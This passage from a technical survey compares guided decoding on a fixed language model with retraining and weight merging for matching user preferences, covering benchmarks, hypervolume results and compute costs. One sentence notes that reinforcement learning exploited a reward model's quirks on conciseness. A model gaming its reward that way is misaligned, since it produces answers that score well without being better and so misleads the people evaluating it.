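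Researchers usually set γ by trying several values on validation prompts. Xie and colleagues, for example, tried a range of strengths on fixed base models. The choice should be based on a measure other than the reward that guides the model, such as human ratings or a separate judge. Wang and colleagues increased the strength for each task and kept the best setting before over-steering or over-optimisation began.

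A sweep can also show that guidance isn't working. Wang and colleagues found no strength at which a value model noticeably helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward dropped even at low settings with one reward model. With another, the best gain was 0.06, and doubling the training data didn't improve it. ARGS did raise the reward on the same task, so guidance could produce better answers. The problem was probably the value model, since changing γ can't correct values that rank the tokens wrongly.

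Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*, replace the sweep with a formula. Their method, SVDecode, has no value model. It briefly tunes a model for a task, derives a shift for each logit from the difference between the tuned and original models' probabilities, and adds γ times that shift during generation. The formula requires example texts in which the correct next token is known. At each position it estimates the strength that would most improve the correct token's probability:

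γ = sum of (target − probability) × shift / sum of shift²

Both sums run over the vocabulary, and the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Suppose the first of three tokens is correct, and the tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and shifts of 1, 0 and −1. The formula gives (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. The software averages these estimates over the example texts and uses the average everywhere.

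The formula is a simplified Newton step, which fits a parabola to the loss and jumps to the parabola's lowest point. The simplification replaces the parabola's true curvature with the sum of squared shifts, which is at least twice as large, so the estimate is cautious. The full Newton step in the example would be 1.15. The average is better described as an average of local estimates than as globally optimal, the term Hu and colleagues use.

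On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, SVDecode raised the average multiple-choice score of a LoRA-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 44.5% to 47.8%. Gains on commonsense questions were mostly between half a point and two points. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the formula contributes. The formula would also be hard to use for a preference such as humour, where there is no single correct next token.

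The variance formula for KL divergence gives another estimate of γ, about √(2ε / variance of V) for a KL budget of ε per token. For the greetings, the variance is 0.0056, so a budget of 0.01 gives γ = 1.9. The actual KL divergence at that setting is 0.015, so the formula is only a rough guide once the shift is noticeable. Entesari and colleagues use the variance as a penalty when they adjust a model's internal activations for each prompt. Their method reached the highest average reward in six of seven tests, with diversity and coherence similar to best-of-*K* sampling.

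### Adjusting the strength to the prompt

A single γ can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. Wang and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these replies at 1 and 2 respectively. At γ = 1, guidance raises the neutral reply's share to only 23%. If the reward model exaggerates this preference by scoring the replies 0 and 3, the share rises to 69%.

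With two replies, this is the same as setting γ to 3, but with more replies, changing the rewards can have effects that changing γ can't. Wang and colleagues consider rewards between 0 and B at a fixed strength. They prove that the user gets the best average result when every reply valued above a certain threshold gets B and every reply below it gets 0. The best threshold equals the average value that the user ends up with.

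If we treat the three greetings as complete answers and set B = 1 and γ = 3, the threshold is 0.46, so "Hello" and "Dear" both get a reward of 1 and "Hi" gets 0. The new probabilities are 31% for "Hi", 62% for "Hello" and 7% for "Dear". The threshold makes "Hello" the most likely greeting, which no value of γ could do with the original scores.

Ordinary reweighting still gives the highest average reward for a given KL divergence. The threshold is optimal under a different limit, on the size of the reward. Its practical advantage is that one very high score, which may be a mistake, can't dominate the others.

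Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold from ten of the base model's answers to each training prompt, replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve, and train the value model on the new rewards. For ARGS, the software recalculates the threshold at every token. On one set of prompts, with γ fixed at the best setting for the unmodified method, the average reward rose from 3.10 to 3.37 for a value model and from 3.26 to 3.40 for ARGS. GPT-4 rated the new answers at least as good as the old ones in 59% to 75% of comparisons. Because ties count as successes, two equally good methods would both score above 50%, so the lower figures may reflect little real improvement.

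### Guiding only some tokens

Other methods from 2026 leave most of the text to the base model. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* applies the value model only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and 1.39 when four are equally likely. The software uses the ordinary guidance formula where the entropy is above a threshold and sets γ to zero elsewhere.

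The paper tested this on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with prompts for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The reward was usually highest when the software guided 20% to 80% of the tokens. Guiding about 20% was often enough to match choosing the best of eight complete answers. Using entropy to choose which tokens to guide worked better than choosing them at random, by their position in the answer or by the model's attention patterns.

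Selective guidance also gave better results at higher γ. When the software guided every token, raising γ sometimes made the answers much worse, as it did for two Qwen3 models on general instructions. Guiding fewer tokens probably helps partly because many confident predictions concern grammar or the rest of a word, where the value model has little to add and its errors can only do harm.

The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 for most models and objectives. The greeting example has an entropy of 0.36, which is below this threshold, so the software would leave that choice to the base model, and the email would nearly always begin with "Hi" at any γ. The method's main weakness is that it can't correct a base model that is confidently wrong. The paper acknowledges that some low-entropy tokens may still greatly affect later text.

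Einbinder and colleagues remove γ. Their method is for yes-or-no objectives such as safety, where the value is the chance that the finished answer will be safe. The software deletes every candidate token whose value is below a threshold *c* and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the rest. If the greetings' values were chances of a safe answer, a threshold of 0.4 would delete "Hi" and leave "Hello" with 90% of the probability and "Dear" with 10%.

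The threshold also limits how often the method changes answers that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the base model's answers are safe 90% of the time, and *c* = 0.2. When an answer's value first drops below 0.2, it has less than a one-in-five chance of ending safely. So for every safe answer that drops below the threshold, at least four unsafe ones do. Only 10% of all answers are unsafe, so the safe answers that the filter would have changed make up at most 2.5% of all answers. This is 2.8% of the safe answers, and at *c* = 0.5 that limit rises to 11%.

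This guarantee requires exact values. With a learned value model, Einbinder and colleagues instead use a separate set of safe answers to choose a threshold that keeps the rate of unnecessary changes below a chosen level. An error in the values matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. The filter is therefore more robust than strong guidance when few values are close to *c*, but it may be less robust when many are. Across several datasets, the filter gave better combinations of safety, helpfulness and similarity to the base model than earlier guidance methods. Because it treats all tokens above the threshold as equally acceptable, it is better suited to a requirement that every answer must meet than to a 70/30 preference.

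## What happens when the two approaches are tested against each other?

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test, on the task of writing one-sentence summaries of Reddit posts. Separate reward models scored two objectives: faithfulness, meaning that the summary makes no claims the post doesn't support, and overall quality. All the language models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

Xie and colleagues kept three of the base models fixed and guided each with an explicit value model at a range of strengths. One base model had only learned to imitate example summaries (supervised fine-tuning), one was tuned for faithfulness, and one was tuned for overall quality. They compared these with Bone Soup, which merges models trained on mixed rewards to make a new model for each preference, and plotted Bone Soup both with and without added guidance.

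Each fixed model's results stayed in a small cluster at every strength tested, while the merged models' results formed a wide front that dominated those clusters. Xie and colleagues conclude that serving different preferences well requires a different base model for each.

Their explanation is that guidance can only reweight the options the base model provides. Suppose the base model gives an unfaithful wording a probability of 99% and a faithful one 1%. Greedy decoding then selects the faithful wording only if γ times the difference in value exceeds log 99, or about 4.6. At γ = 5, its value must be about 0.92 higher. If tuning had already raised the faithful wording to 30%, a difference of 0.17 would be enough.

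This describes the mechanism correctly, but it doesn't show that a fixed model can't serve a range of preferences. Even an ideal model retrained with a KL penalty is a reweighting of the base model. The fixed model's performance in this test depends on whether the guidance was accurate and strong enough.

### Weaknesses of the fixed-model test

The chart covers only one trade-off, and explicit guidance was weak on it. Adding explicit guidance to Bone Soup raised its hypervolume only from 2.563 to 2.582, and the hypervolume fell to 2.501 when the two value models were merged into one. A value model that improves a merged model so little is unlikely to move a fixed one very far. On helpfulness and humour, by contrast, explicit guidance raised Bone Soup's hypervolume by about 16%.

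The faithfulness value model was probably part of the problem, since it was slow and unstable to train. Implicit guidance worked better than explicit guidance for these summaries and brought Bone Soup to 2.724 with merged value models. But the curves for the fixed models show results with explicit guidance.

The strengths may also have been too low. Xie and colleagues don't list the strengths for this chart, but their candidates when tuning γ were 0.1, 0.2, 1, 3 and 5. Whether 5 is enough depends on how much the values vary. Their reinforcement learning had an early-stopping threshold of 5 for KL divergence, and summaries could have up to 48 tokens, so a model that reached the threshold over a full-length summary would have a KL divergence of about 0.1 per token. For guidance, the KL divergence per token is roughly half of γ² times the variance of the values, so matching that takes a γ of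 about 0.46 divided by the values' standard deviation. The required γ is 4.6 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but about 23 if it is 0.02.

Xie and colleagues also don't say whether they varied the preference weights μ for the fixed models or only γ. If μ stayed the same, changing γ could only move each fixed model's results along one path, while Bone Soup received a new mixture for every preference. We would then expect the fixed models to produce a narrower set of results.

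Another experiment in the same paper suggests that changing the weights on the value models does change a guided model's behaviour. Xie and colleagues blended two value models in different proportions and used each blend to guide a fixed base model, as their definition of the test requires. For helpfulness against harmlessness and helpfulness against humour, the reward curves rose above the straight line between the two ends. For the summaries, a few points fell slightly below it. Balanced blends therefore did at least as well as an average of the two extremes in nearly every case. However, a curve with this shape can still cover only a small range of rewards.

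A fairer test would guide the supervised model at every setting of the preference weights, raise γ for each until the summaries got worse, and compare the hypervolume of the results with Bone Soup's. Xie and colleagues report no hypervolumes for the fixed models, so the size of the gap is unknown even for the strengths they tried.

### Methods without added guidance

They do report hypervolumes for several other methods on all three trade-offs:

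| Method | Helpfulness and humour | Faithfulness and summary quality | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 6.789 | 1.980 | 4.739 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 8.386 | 2.032 | 5.841 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 3.519 | 2.647 | 1.989 |
| MOD | 8.224 | 2.020 | 6.220 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.538 | 2.048 | 6.053 |
| Bone Soup | 9.457 | 2.563 | 6.873 |

Bone Soup has the largest hypervolume on both assistant tasks, about 11% above the next best method. On the summaries, its hypervolume is 25% above that of Rewarded Soups but slightly below that of Rewards-in-Context, which writes the desired rewards into the prompt. Rewards-in-Context follows the user's preferences less reliably on this task, though, with a controllability score of 0.836 against 0.964 for Bone Soup.

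Multi-objective RLHF does worse than Rewarded Soups on all three trade-offs, which is odd because it trains a separate model directly on each user's weighted reward. For that reason, Xie and colleagues treat it as an oracle, a standard that methods that need less compute try to approach. If training had worked perfectly, Rewarded Soups, which averages the weights of two specialised models, could not have earned a higher weighted reward at the same KL penalty.

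The number of settings tested may explain part of the gap in hypervolume. Multi-objective RLHF has a controllability score of 0.933 on two of the trade-offs, which matches 14 correct pairs out of 15 and so suggests six settings, since six settings make 15 pairs. Rewarded Soups has up to eleven points on its front. Testing fewer settings tends to lower the hypervolume, even if every model is equally good. In the invented example from the start, the full front had a hypervolume of 11, but its two end points alone would have 7. The rest of the gap probably comes from imperfect training. The hypervolumes therefore show that merging beat these particular training runs, not that it is better than ideal retraining.

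### Combining the same tuned models in two ways

MOD and Rewarded Soups both start from one tuned model per objective, but Rewarded Soups averages the models' weights, while MOD mixes their outputs. Comparing them is informative because MOD is equivalent to guiding the fixed reference model with the tuned models' implicit values, although it has to run all the tuned models.

In Xie and colleagues' table, the results of MOD, the guided fixed model, don't collapse into a cluster. On the summaries, MOD's front has ten points and a controllability score of 0.982, compared with seven points and 0.909 for Rewarded Soups. The average squared distance between neighbouring results is 0.043 for MOD, 0.046 for Rewarded Soups and 0.080 for Bone Soup. MOD's results are therefore spread about as widely as those from ordinary merging, but less widely than Bone Soup's. Bone Soup and Rewarded Soups both make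 a merged model for each preference, so Bone Soup's advantage comes from better training and merging coefficients, and a changing base model is not enough to explain its wide front.

Lin and colleagues also compared MOD with Rewarded Soups and found a much larger difference than Xie and colleagues did. They used DPO to tune one copy of Alpaca-7B, an older instruction-following model, for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. MOD, which mixes the models' outputs, reached a hypervolume of 89.96, while Rewarded Soups, which averages their weights, reached 69.79. Xie and colleagues used PPO for their specialised models, and the two methods were within 4% of each other on every trade-off.

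The training settings may explain why averaging did so badly with DPO. Lin and colleagues trained these models with the same settings as their reward models, including a high learning rate and a coefficient of 0.01. In DPO that coefficient acts as the KL penalty, and such a small value lets the model move far from where it started. Averaging works best when tuning has changed the weights only slightly. Mixing the outputs doesn't require small weight changes, because every tuned model still computes its own probabilities.

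### Value guidance against PPO and DPO

Han and colleagues found that a fixed LLaMA-7B with a value model beat the same model retrained with PPO. The task was again summarisation, using a dataset of 96,000 texts, summaries and human ratings. They trained for three objectives separately: attribution (every claim comes from the source), covering the main ideas, and conciseness. GPT-4 compared the summaries, and the table gives the share of comparisons that value guidance won against each opponent:

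| Objective | Unguided fine-tuned model | PPO | PPO with tree search | Best of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 73.1% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 49.7% |
| Main ideas | 77.0% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Conciseness | 74.9% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 49.2% |
| Average | 75.0% | 60.1% | 57.0% | 49.1% |

Guided decoding uses extra computation for every token, so it could win for that reason alone. To make the comparison fairer, Han and colleagues gave the PPO model a tree search over possible continuations that used the same amount of computation. Guided decoding still won 57% of the time. It also roughly matched picking the best of 128 complete answers, a strong but computation-heavy method.

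Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on multi-turn conversations, this time using Llama-2 7B and adding DPO. Value guidance won 55% of comparisons with DPO. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that neither method had been trained on, the unguided model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and value guidance 4.29. They used the DPO checkpoint with the best win rate against the unguided model, so DPO's results don't reflect a poor choice of checkpoint.

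PPO was a weak baseline on the conversations. Han and colleagues tried three implementations and more than 20 combinations of settings, and all were unstable. Their result is good evidence that value guidance was easier to get working, but it doesn't show how guidance compares with a successful PPO run.

Han and colleagues also combined the three summary objectives with equal weights. For guidance, they added up the scores of the three value models. This produced higher rewards than both Rewarded Soups, built from three PPO models, and a single PPO run on the sum of the rewards. The single PPO run alternated between objectives during training. A checkpoint from the middle of the run had a reasonable balance, but by the end the model had collapsed on one of the objectives.

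This result favors a fixed base model, but it tests only one preference, equal weights. A method that does best there can still fail a user who cares almost entirely about conciseness. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' finding about a wide range of preferences.

### Reward at the same distance from the base model

Changing a model's behaviour more strongly usually raises the reward, so a method can win a comparison simply because the researchers let it move further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues avoid this by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence from the base model. They varied γ for token-level guidance, the number of candidates *K* for methods that choose among samples, and the KL penalty for models trained with PPO, DPO or IPO, a relative of DPO with different regularisation. The base model and the value model were both the smallest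 version of Google's PaLM 2.

When the reward was the length of the answer, token-level guidance gave a better tradeoff than all three kinds of training. Choosing among chunks with a value model trained by temporal-difference learning did even better. With 6 candidates per chunk, it matched best-of-*K* sampling with 50 complete answers.

On helpfulness and harmlessness, where a larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers, token-level guidance improved little on the trained models, but choosing among chunks raised the win rate substantially. Choosing among chunks also beat IPO on summaries, though best-of-*K* sampling did better still on both tasks.

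These curves probably understate the advantage of choosing chunks. For best-of-*K* sampling, Mudgal and colleagues use the upper bound

KL divergence ≤ log K − (K − 1) / K

which is 2.93 for *K* = 50. For chunks, they multiply the bound by the number of chunks in an answer, so six candidates cost at most 0.96 per chunk. The trained models' curves don't rely on this bound. If the true divergence for chunks is lower, their curve moves to the left and looks better. Measuring divergence over complete answers also favours the trained models over token-level guidance, because it is the tradeoff that PPO, DPO and IPO optimise.

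In a test on answer length, Mudgal and colleagues let the DPO model write several complete answers and kept the longest. At 4, 8 and 16 samples, choosing among chunks from the fixed model still gave longer answers for the same KL divergence, so extra samples don't fully explain its advantage either.

### Token-level reward models against tuned models

Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between GenARM and DPO when both started from the same LLaMA-7B model. GPT-4 compared their answers to 300 prompts. GenARM won 48.0%, tied 6.9% and lost 45.1%, which is a score of 51.4% if each tie counts as half a win. With 300 prompts, the standard error of that score is nearly 3 percentage points, so GenARM's small lead could easily be due to chance. Two older methods of steering the same fixed model, ARGS and Transfer-Q, scored only 26.9% and 33.7% against DPO, which shows how much the quality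 of the guidance matters.

The two approaches no longer tied when the base model was much larger than the reward model. Xu and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and compared each with a DPO-trained version of the same size. GenARM did better than DPO at 7 billion and slightly worse at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement over the unguided model, but training the large model itself was still better.

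Xu and colleagues tested a range of preferences on Alpaca-7B by varying the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between the two than Rewarded Soups did. Its trade-offs were comparable to those of multi-objective reinforcement learning, which had trained a new model for each balance. GPT-4 judged the answers to 500 prompts, so the result doesn't depend on the reward models used in training. This is direct evidence that a guided fixed model can cover a range of compromises.

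Lin and colleagues tested GenARM on the same base model, and this time its results clustered, with gaps along the front. Their own method, PARM, spread its results evenly:

| Method | Base model | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Merged for each preference | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| MOD | Mixture of two tuned models | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | Fixed | 99.34 | 0.80 |
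| PARM | Fixed | 113.38 | 2.59 |

PARM and GenARM guide the same fixed model, so GenARM's clusters must come from its guidance. Lin and colleagues attribute them to training separate reward models that never learn to balance the objectives.

GenARM may also have covered the range in the first test partly because the guidance towards harmlessness was much stronger. In that test, Xu and colleagues let the coefficient on harmlessness rise to 5 as the coefficient on helpfulness fell from 1 to 0. In Lin and colleagues' test, the two coefficients always sum to 1, so the one on harmlessness never exceeds 1. If the harmlessness reward model gives one token twice the probability of another, a coefficient of 1 doubles the odds of that token over the other, and a coefficient of 5 multiplies them by 32. PARM also trained for two epochs (passes through the data) and GenARM for one, which may have widened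 the gap.

GenARM is also an example of why one measure isn't enough. It has a larger hypervolume than both methods that tune the base model, which means its results cover a larger area of the reward space. But it has the lowest mean inner product, which weights each reward by the user's preferences, so its results suit individual users less well.

Xie and colleagues, who developed UniARM, report that it improves on PARM by a further 18.5% in hypervolume and 30.2% in mean inner product on the safety task, which is evidence that guidance for fixed models is still improving. At 13 and 65 billion parameters, they left out Rewarded Soups and MOD because training those models would have cost too much, and Lin and colleagues did the same at 65 billion. The results at these sizes therefore compare guidance methods but don't show whether guidance beats a large tuned model. Lin and colleagues also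 didn't test PAD, a related token-level method that they describe as aimed at personalised preferences rather than trade-offs between objectives.

### Why the results disagree

The tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| Test | Preferences tested | Trained opponents | Judge | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed against merged models | A range on one trade-off | Bone Soup | Reward models used in training | Merged |
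| Value Augmented Sampling | Single objectives and one equal mixture | PPO, DPO, Rewarded Soups | Reward models and GPT-4 | Guided |
| Controlled Decoding, token level | Single rewards | PPO, DPO, IPO | Answer length and PaLM 2 | Guided for length, little difference for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| GenARM | Overall preference and a range on one trade-off | DPO, Rewarded Soups, multi-objective RL | GPT-4 | Guided or equal at 7 billion parameters, DPO at 70 billion |
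| PARM | Eleven settings on one trade-off | Rewarded Soups, MOD | Separate reward models | Guided |

Value-model quality probably explains a lot of the variation in results. In Mudgal and colleagues' tests, the same token-level method did well for length and poorly for helpfulness and harmlessness. Length can be measured exactly, so its labels have no noise. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the value models picked the answer that people preferred only about 63% of the time, even when given both answers in full, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. Predicting the reward of an unfinished answer is harder still. Han and colleagues showed the effect of value-model quality more directly, finding that their guided model's reward increased as the value model became more accurate.

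The value model's design also matters. Xie and colleagues scored the whole vocabulary in a single pass, a method Han and colleagues had found unreliable for rare tokens. Raising γ would have amplified any such errors along with the useful differences.

Greedy decoding can hide small improvements. Suppose the second most likely token has a value 0.05 higher than the most likely one. At γ = 5, guidance multiplies its odds against the top token by e^0.25, or 1.28. Under greedy decoding, this changes the output only if the token already had at least 78% of the top token's probability, whereas under sampling every such change makes good answers slightly more common, and the changes add up over the text. Han and colleagues sampled from the guided probabilities in their summary tests. Xie and colleagues describe their method as greedy but also list sampling at a temperature of 1 in their decoding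 settings, so it isn't clear how much greedy decoding affected the clusters.

Differences too small to detect in one token can add up over a chunk, which is consistent with the advantage Mudgal and colleagues found in choosing among chunks. A test of token-level guidance can therefore underestimate what the same value model could do with a fixed base model.

The trained baselines also vary in strength. PPO failed on Han and colleagues' conversations, and Lin and colleagues' version of Rewarded Soups averaged DPO models whose weights may have moved too far apart. Bone Soup outperformed Rewarded Soups in every comparison between the two in the hypervolume table. But Lin and colleagues didn't test Bone Soup, and the Bone Soup paper didn't test PARM, so neither paper compares the best method for fixed models with the best method for merging.

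Finally, the scoring can be biased toward one side. In the fixed-against-merged chart, the same reward models scored the summaries and supplied the rewards for training Bone Soup's models. Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's quirks, as PPO did with conciseness in Han and colleagues' tests, so some summaries on the wide front might score well without being better.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge merged models with added guidance, but only on two trade-offs, helpfulness with harmlessness and helpfulness with humour. The win rates generally followed the preference weights, though not always in the right order. They attribute the ordering errors to a mismatch between GPT-4's preferences and those of the reward models used in training. They did not use GPT-4 to judge the fixed models or to test the trade-off on which they formed clusters.

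The judges in the other tests also have faults, but several were separate from the training signal. Lin and colleagues trained PARM on labelled pairs of answers and scored it with existing reward models. Xu and colleagues trained on similar pairs and used GPT-4 as the judge. A method tested this way can still exploit a bias that the labels and the judge share, such as a preference for longer answers, but it can't directly learn the judge's individual errors.

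### How far the older results still apply

Most of these comparisons used language models from 2023 or earlier, so their rankings of particular training algorithms are out of date. For example, an unstable PPO run on Llama-2 is weak evidence about what a developer could achieve with a newer model and a better training set-up.

Newer models may also be harder to guide. Developers have usually already tuned them extensively for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a value model has less to add on those objectives. This may explain why Wang and colleagues got no noticeable benefit from a value model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although ARGS succeeded on the same task, so the fixed model still had room to improve.

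PARM's evenly spread front is less likely to be out of date, because it shows what is possible. One fixed model produced a wide range of compromises, so a fixed base model doesn't necessarily limit a user to a small cluster of them. Whether guidance or retraining gives the better compromise on a current model depends on how well the developer can train the value model and the retrained model it competes with.

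## What does each approach cost, and how fast does it take on a new preference?

Retraining does most of its computation before the first user arrives, whereas guided decoding adds computation to every token. Which approach needs less compute overall therefore depends on how much text the model will generate for each preference. The choice also depends on memory, how long users will wait, and whether the next preference is a new mixture of known objectives or something nobody has trained for.

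### Training and set-up

Training each explicit value model took Xie and colleagues an average of 22 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the graphics processors that run language models. Training value models for two objectives would take about 44 GPU-hours, and the same two models would then work for every mixture of those objectives. Implicit value models need no extra training if the developer has already tuned a model for each objective.

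Training a scoring network usually takes less computation than tuning a language model of the same size. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that PPO has to load and run two extra models during training, the reference model and a value estimator. DPO has to run the reference model, and training a reward model requires neither. Training an explicit value model takes additional computation, though, because the base model usually has to generate the training answers first and a reward model has to score them.

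Retraining takes a full run for each preference setting, or eleven runs for eleven settings. Merging takes one run per objective. Bone Soup needs the same amount of training as Rewarded Soups if the developer picks a dominant weight *b* without testing other values. Trying three values of *b*, each for a fifth of the usual number of steps, adds 60% more training.

After that, a new mixture takes very little work with either guidance or merging. Averaging two models with 7 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter, means reading 28 gigabytes and writing 14. A GPU that moves a terabyte per second could do this in about 0.04 seconds if both models were already in its memory. Loading them from disk would take much longer.

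Choosing the guidance strength γ can also take time. Five candidate strengths and eleven settings of the preference weights make 55 combinations to test. Xie and colleagues avoid most of this testing by choosing one strength per task.

### Computation for each token

A tuned or merged model generates each token with one pass, meaning one run of the network on the latest token. Guidance adds at least one more. The table gives the totals for *n* objectives, including the base model's own pass:

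| Method | Networks to train | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tuned models | 1 per preference | 1 |
| Merged model | n | 1 |
| MOD (mixing tuned models' outputs) | n | n |
| Explicit value models | n | 1 + n |
| Explicit value models merged into one | n | 2 |
| Implicit value models | n | 1 + 2n |
| Implicit value models merged into one | n | 3 |
| PARM (one value model for all preferences) | 1 | 2 |
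| Explicit value models scoring k candidates separately | n | 1 + k × n |

The totals for implicit value models follow Xie and colleagues' formulas, which count one pass through the tuned model and one through the reference for each of the n objectives. All the objectives share one reference, so running it once would reduce the total to n + 2 passes, or n + 1 if the base model is itself the reference.

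Xie and colleagues also timed these methods on Llama-2 7B. Bone Soup without guidance was the fastest, as expected, since it needs only one pass. MOD and guidance with a merged explicit value model came next, and the versions that ran every value model separately were the slowest. Merging the value models nearly halved the run time, which is somewhat more than the pass counts predict. With two objectives, merging reduces explicit guidance from three passes to two, a saving of a third, and implicit guidance from five to three, a saving of 40%. Running several large networks probably adds overhead that the pass counts don't include.

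Scoring candidates separately is far more expensive. Han and colleagues give formulas for the computation, which reduce to the following if *m* is the cost of a base model pass, *v* that of a value model pass and *r* that of a reward model pass:

- tuned model: m
- value guidance with k candidates: m + k × v
- best-of-K sampling: K × (m + r)

In Han and colleagues' summary test, *k* was 20. If the value model is as large as the base model, guidance takes 21*m* of computation. Best-of-128 sampling takes at least 128*m*, or 6.1 times as much, even without counting the reward model. This agrees with their claim that guidance uses at least six times less computation than best-of-128 for similar quality. Guidance also has a higher win rate than ordinary PPO, but it takes 21 times as much computation as generating from a tuned model.

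Both papers model total computation as growing with the square of the answer's length, because generating each new token involves processing all the earlier ones. For short answers, the fixed work per token makes up more of the total. The ratios between methods stay roughly the same either way.

### Cheaper scoring and smaller value models

The most direct way to speed up generation is to score the whole vocabulary in one pass, as Rashid and colleagues do with a network called FaRMA. On the Reddit summary task, generation with FaRMA took an average of 2.99 seconds, compared with 19.4 seconds for methods that score candidates one at a time. However, scores for rare tokens can become unreliable, as Han and colleagues found with their own single-pass design.

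A smaller value model also reduces compute. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia value model to guide Llama-2 7B in conversations. If compute is proportional to model size and *k* is 20, this reduces the total from the equivalent of 21 base model passes to about 3.9. The answers were worse than with a larger value model but still won 68% of comparisons with the unguided model.

Pythia and Llama divide text into tokens differently. A value model that scores one candidate text at a time can work with a base model that uses different tokens, because the software can convert each text into the value model's own tokens. A single-pass value model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so its vocabulary has to match the base model's. Scoring candidates separately is slower but works with more combinations of models.

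The savings are greatest when the base model is very large. Lin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter PARM to guide a fixed 65-billion-parameter model. If computation is proportional to model size, this adds about 11% to the computation per token. GenARM would add 22% for two objectives, because it runs a separate reward model for each. The developer also avoids tuning the 65-billion-parameter model, which needs far more hardware than tuning the small one. However, some quality is lost, as in the test where a 7-billion-parameter GenARM achieved only part of the improvement that DPO gave a 70-billion-parameter model.

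The scoring network can reuse the base model's processing of the text instead of starting again from the words. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) feeds the base model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits, into a network with 2.8 million parameters. That network scored 64 complete answers in 0.098 milliseconds, compared with an average of 2.38 seconds for four reward models with about 8 billion parameters each.

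That comparison overstates the small network's speed advantage, because it leaves out the separate pass that recomputed the hidden states, which took another 0.13 seconds, and because the large reward models ran on slower software. Even with the extra pass, scoring was 18 times faster. The base model took 0.65 seconds to write 64 short answers and about 11 seconds to write 64 long ones, so scoring was a small part of the total time.

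### When does retraining pay for itself?

Suppose a GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second without guidance, a value model doubles the cost of each token, and retraining for one preference takes 100 GPU-hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works. Each guided token costs an extra 0.001 GPU-seconds, and 100 GPU-hours is 360,000 GPU-seconds. Retraining therefore pays for itself after

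360,000 / 0.001 = 360 million tokens

for that preference. This is 1.2 million answers of 300 tokens each. A company that wants one tone for all its customer service might reach that total quickly. One person who reads 6,000 tokens a day would take 164 years.

Changing the method changes the answer a lot:

| Alternative to retraining | Extra cost per token | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Value model as large as the base model, one pass | 100% | 360 million tokens |
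| Value model one-seventh as large, one pass | 14% | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Equally large value model, 20 candidates scored separately | 2,000% | 18 million tokens |

The table leaves out the compute used to train the value model. If training takes 22 GPU-hours and the developer serves only one preference, the first figure falls from 360 million to 281 million. A developer who serves many preferences can use the same value model for all of them, so the training compute per preference soon becomes negligible.

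Merging improves the case for retraining because two tuned models cover every mixture of the two objectives. Tuning both takes 200 GPU-hours, at 100 each. Compared with guidance that doubles the compute per token, this uses less compute overall after 720 million tokens in total, or 7.2 million per preference if a hundred preferences share the total equally. A value model one-seventh as large would raise the total to about 5 billion tokens.

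### Memory and delay

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Eleven separately tuned copies would take 154 gigabytes, while a fixed base model with one equally large value model would take 28 gigabytes.

LoRA adapters make separate versions much smaller. Xie and colleagues tuned their Llama-2 7B models with rank-64 adapters, whose thin matrices have 64 columns or rows. An adapter of this rank that changes two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers contains about 34 million weights and takes up 67 megabytes, so eleven fit in less than a gigabyte. A value model can also be an adapter on the base model's weights, which saves memory but not computation.

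Guidance also needs extra memory for each conversation. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed. For Llama-2 7B, these take about half a megabyte per token, or roughly a gigabyte for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. A value model of the same size needs the same amount of memory for its own results.

A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold about 60 such conversations with the base model alone, but only about 25 with a value model of the same size added. If memory limits the number of users, guidance can therefore more than double the cost per token, even though it only doubles the computation.

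Using a value model doesn't have to increase delay as much as it increases computation. A single-pass value model reads the same text as the base model, so the two can run at the same time on different GPUs. A value model that scores a shortlist can't start until the base model has produced it. Searching over several partial answers takes longer still. Xie and colleagues found that keeping four nearly doubled the run time of guided decoding.

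When the software chooses among chunks, shorter chunks let the user see the first words sooner. But in Mudgal and colleagues' test on helpfulness and harmlessness, shorter chunks generally gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence.

### Serving users with different preferences together

Companies keep costs down by generating answers for many users at once, in a batch. At each step the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, but it can use one read for every user in the batch. Reading 14 gigabytes of weights at 2 terabytes per second takes 7 milliseconds, whether the batch has one user or fifty.

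This favours guidance when users want different things. Users share the same base model and value models, and only the final addition of scores differs between them, so the software can give each user their own preference weights μ and guidance strength γ without splitting the batch. With a value model as large as the base model, reading the model weights takes 14 milliseconds per step for the whole batch.

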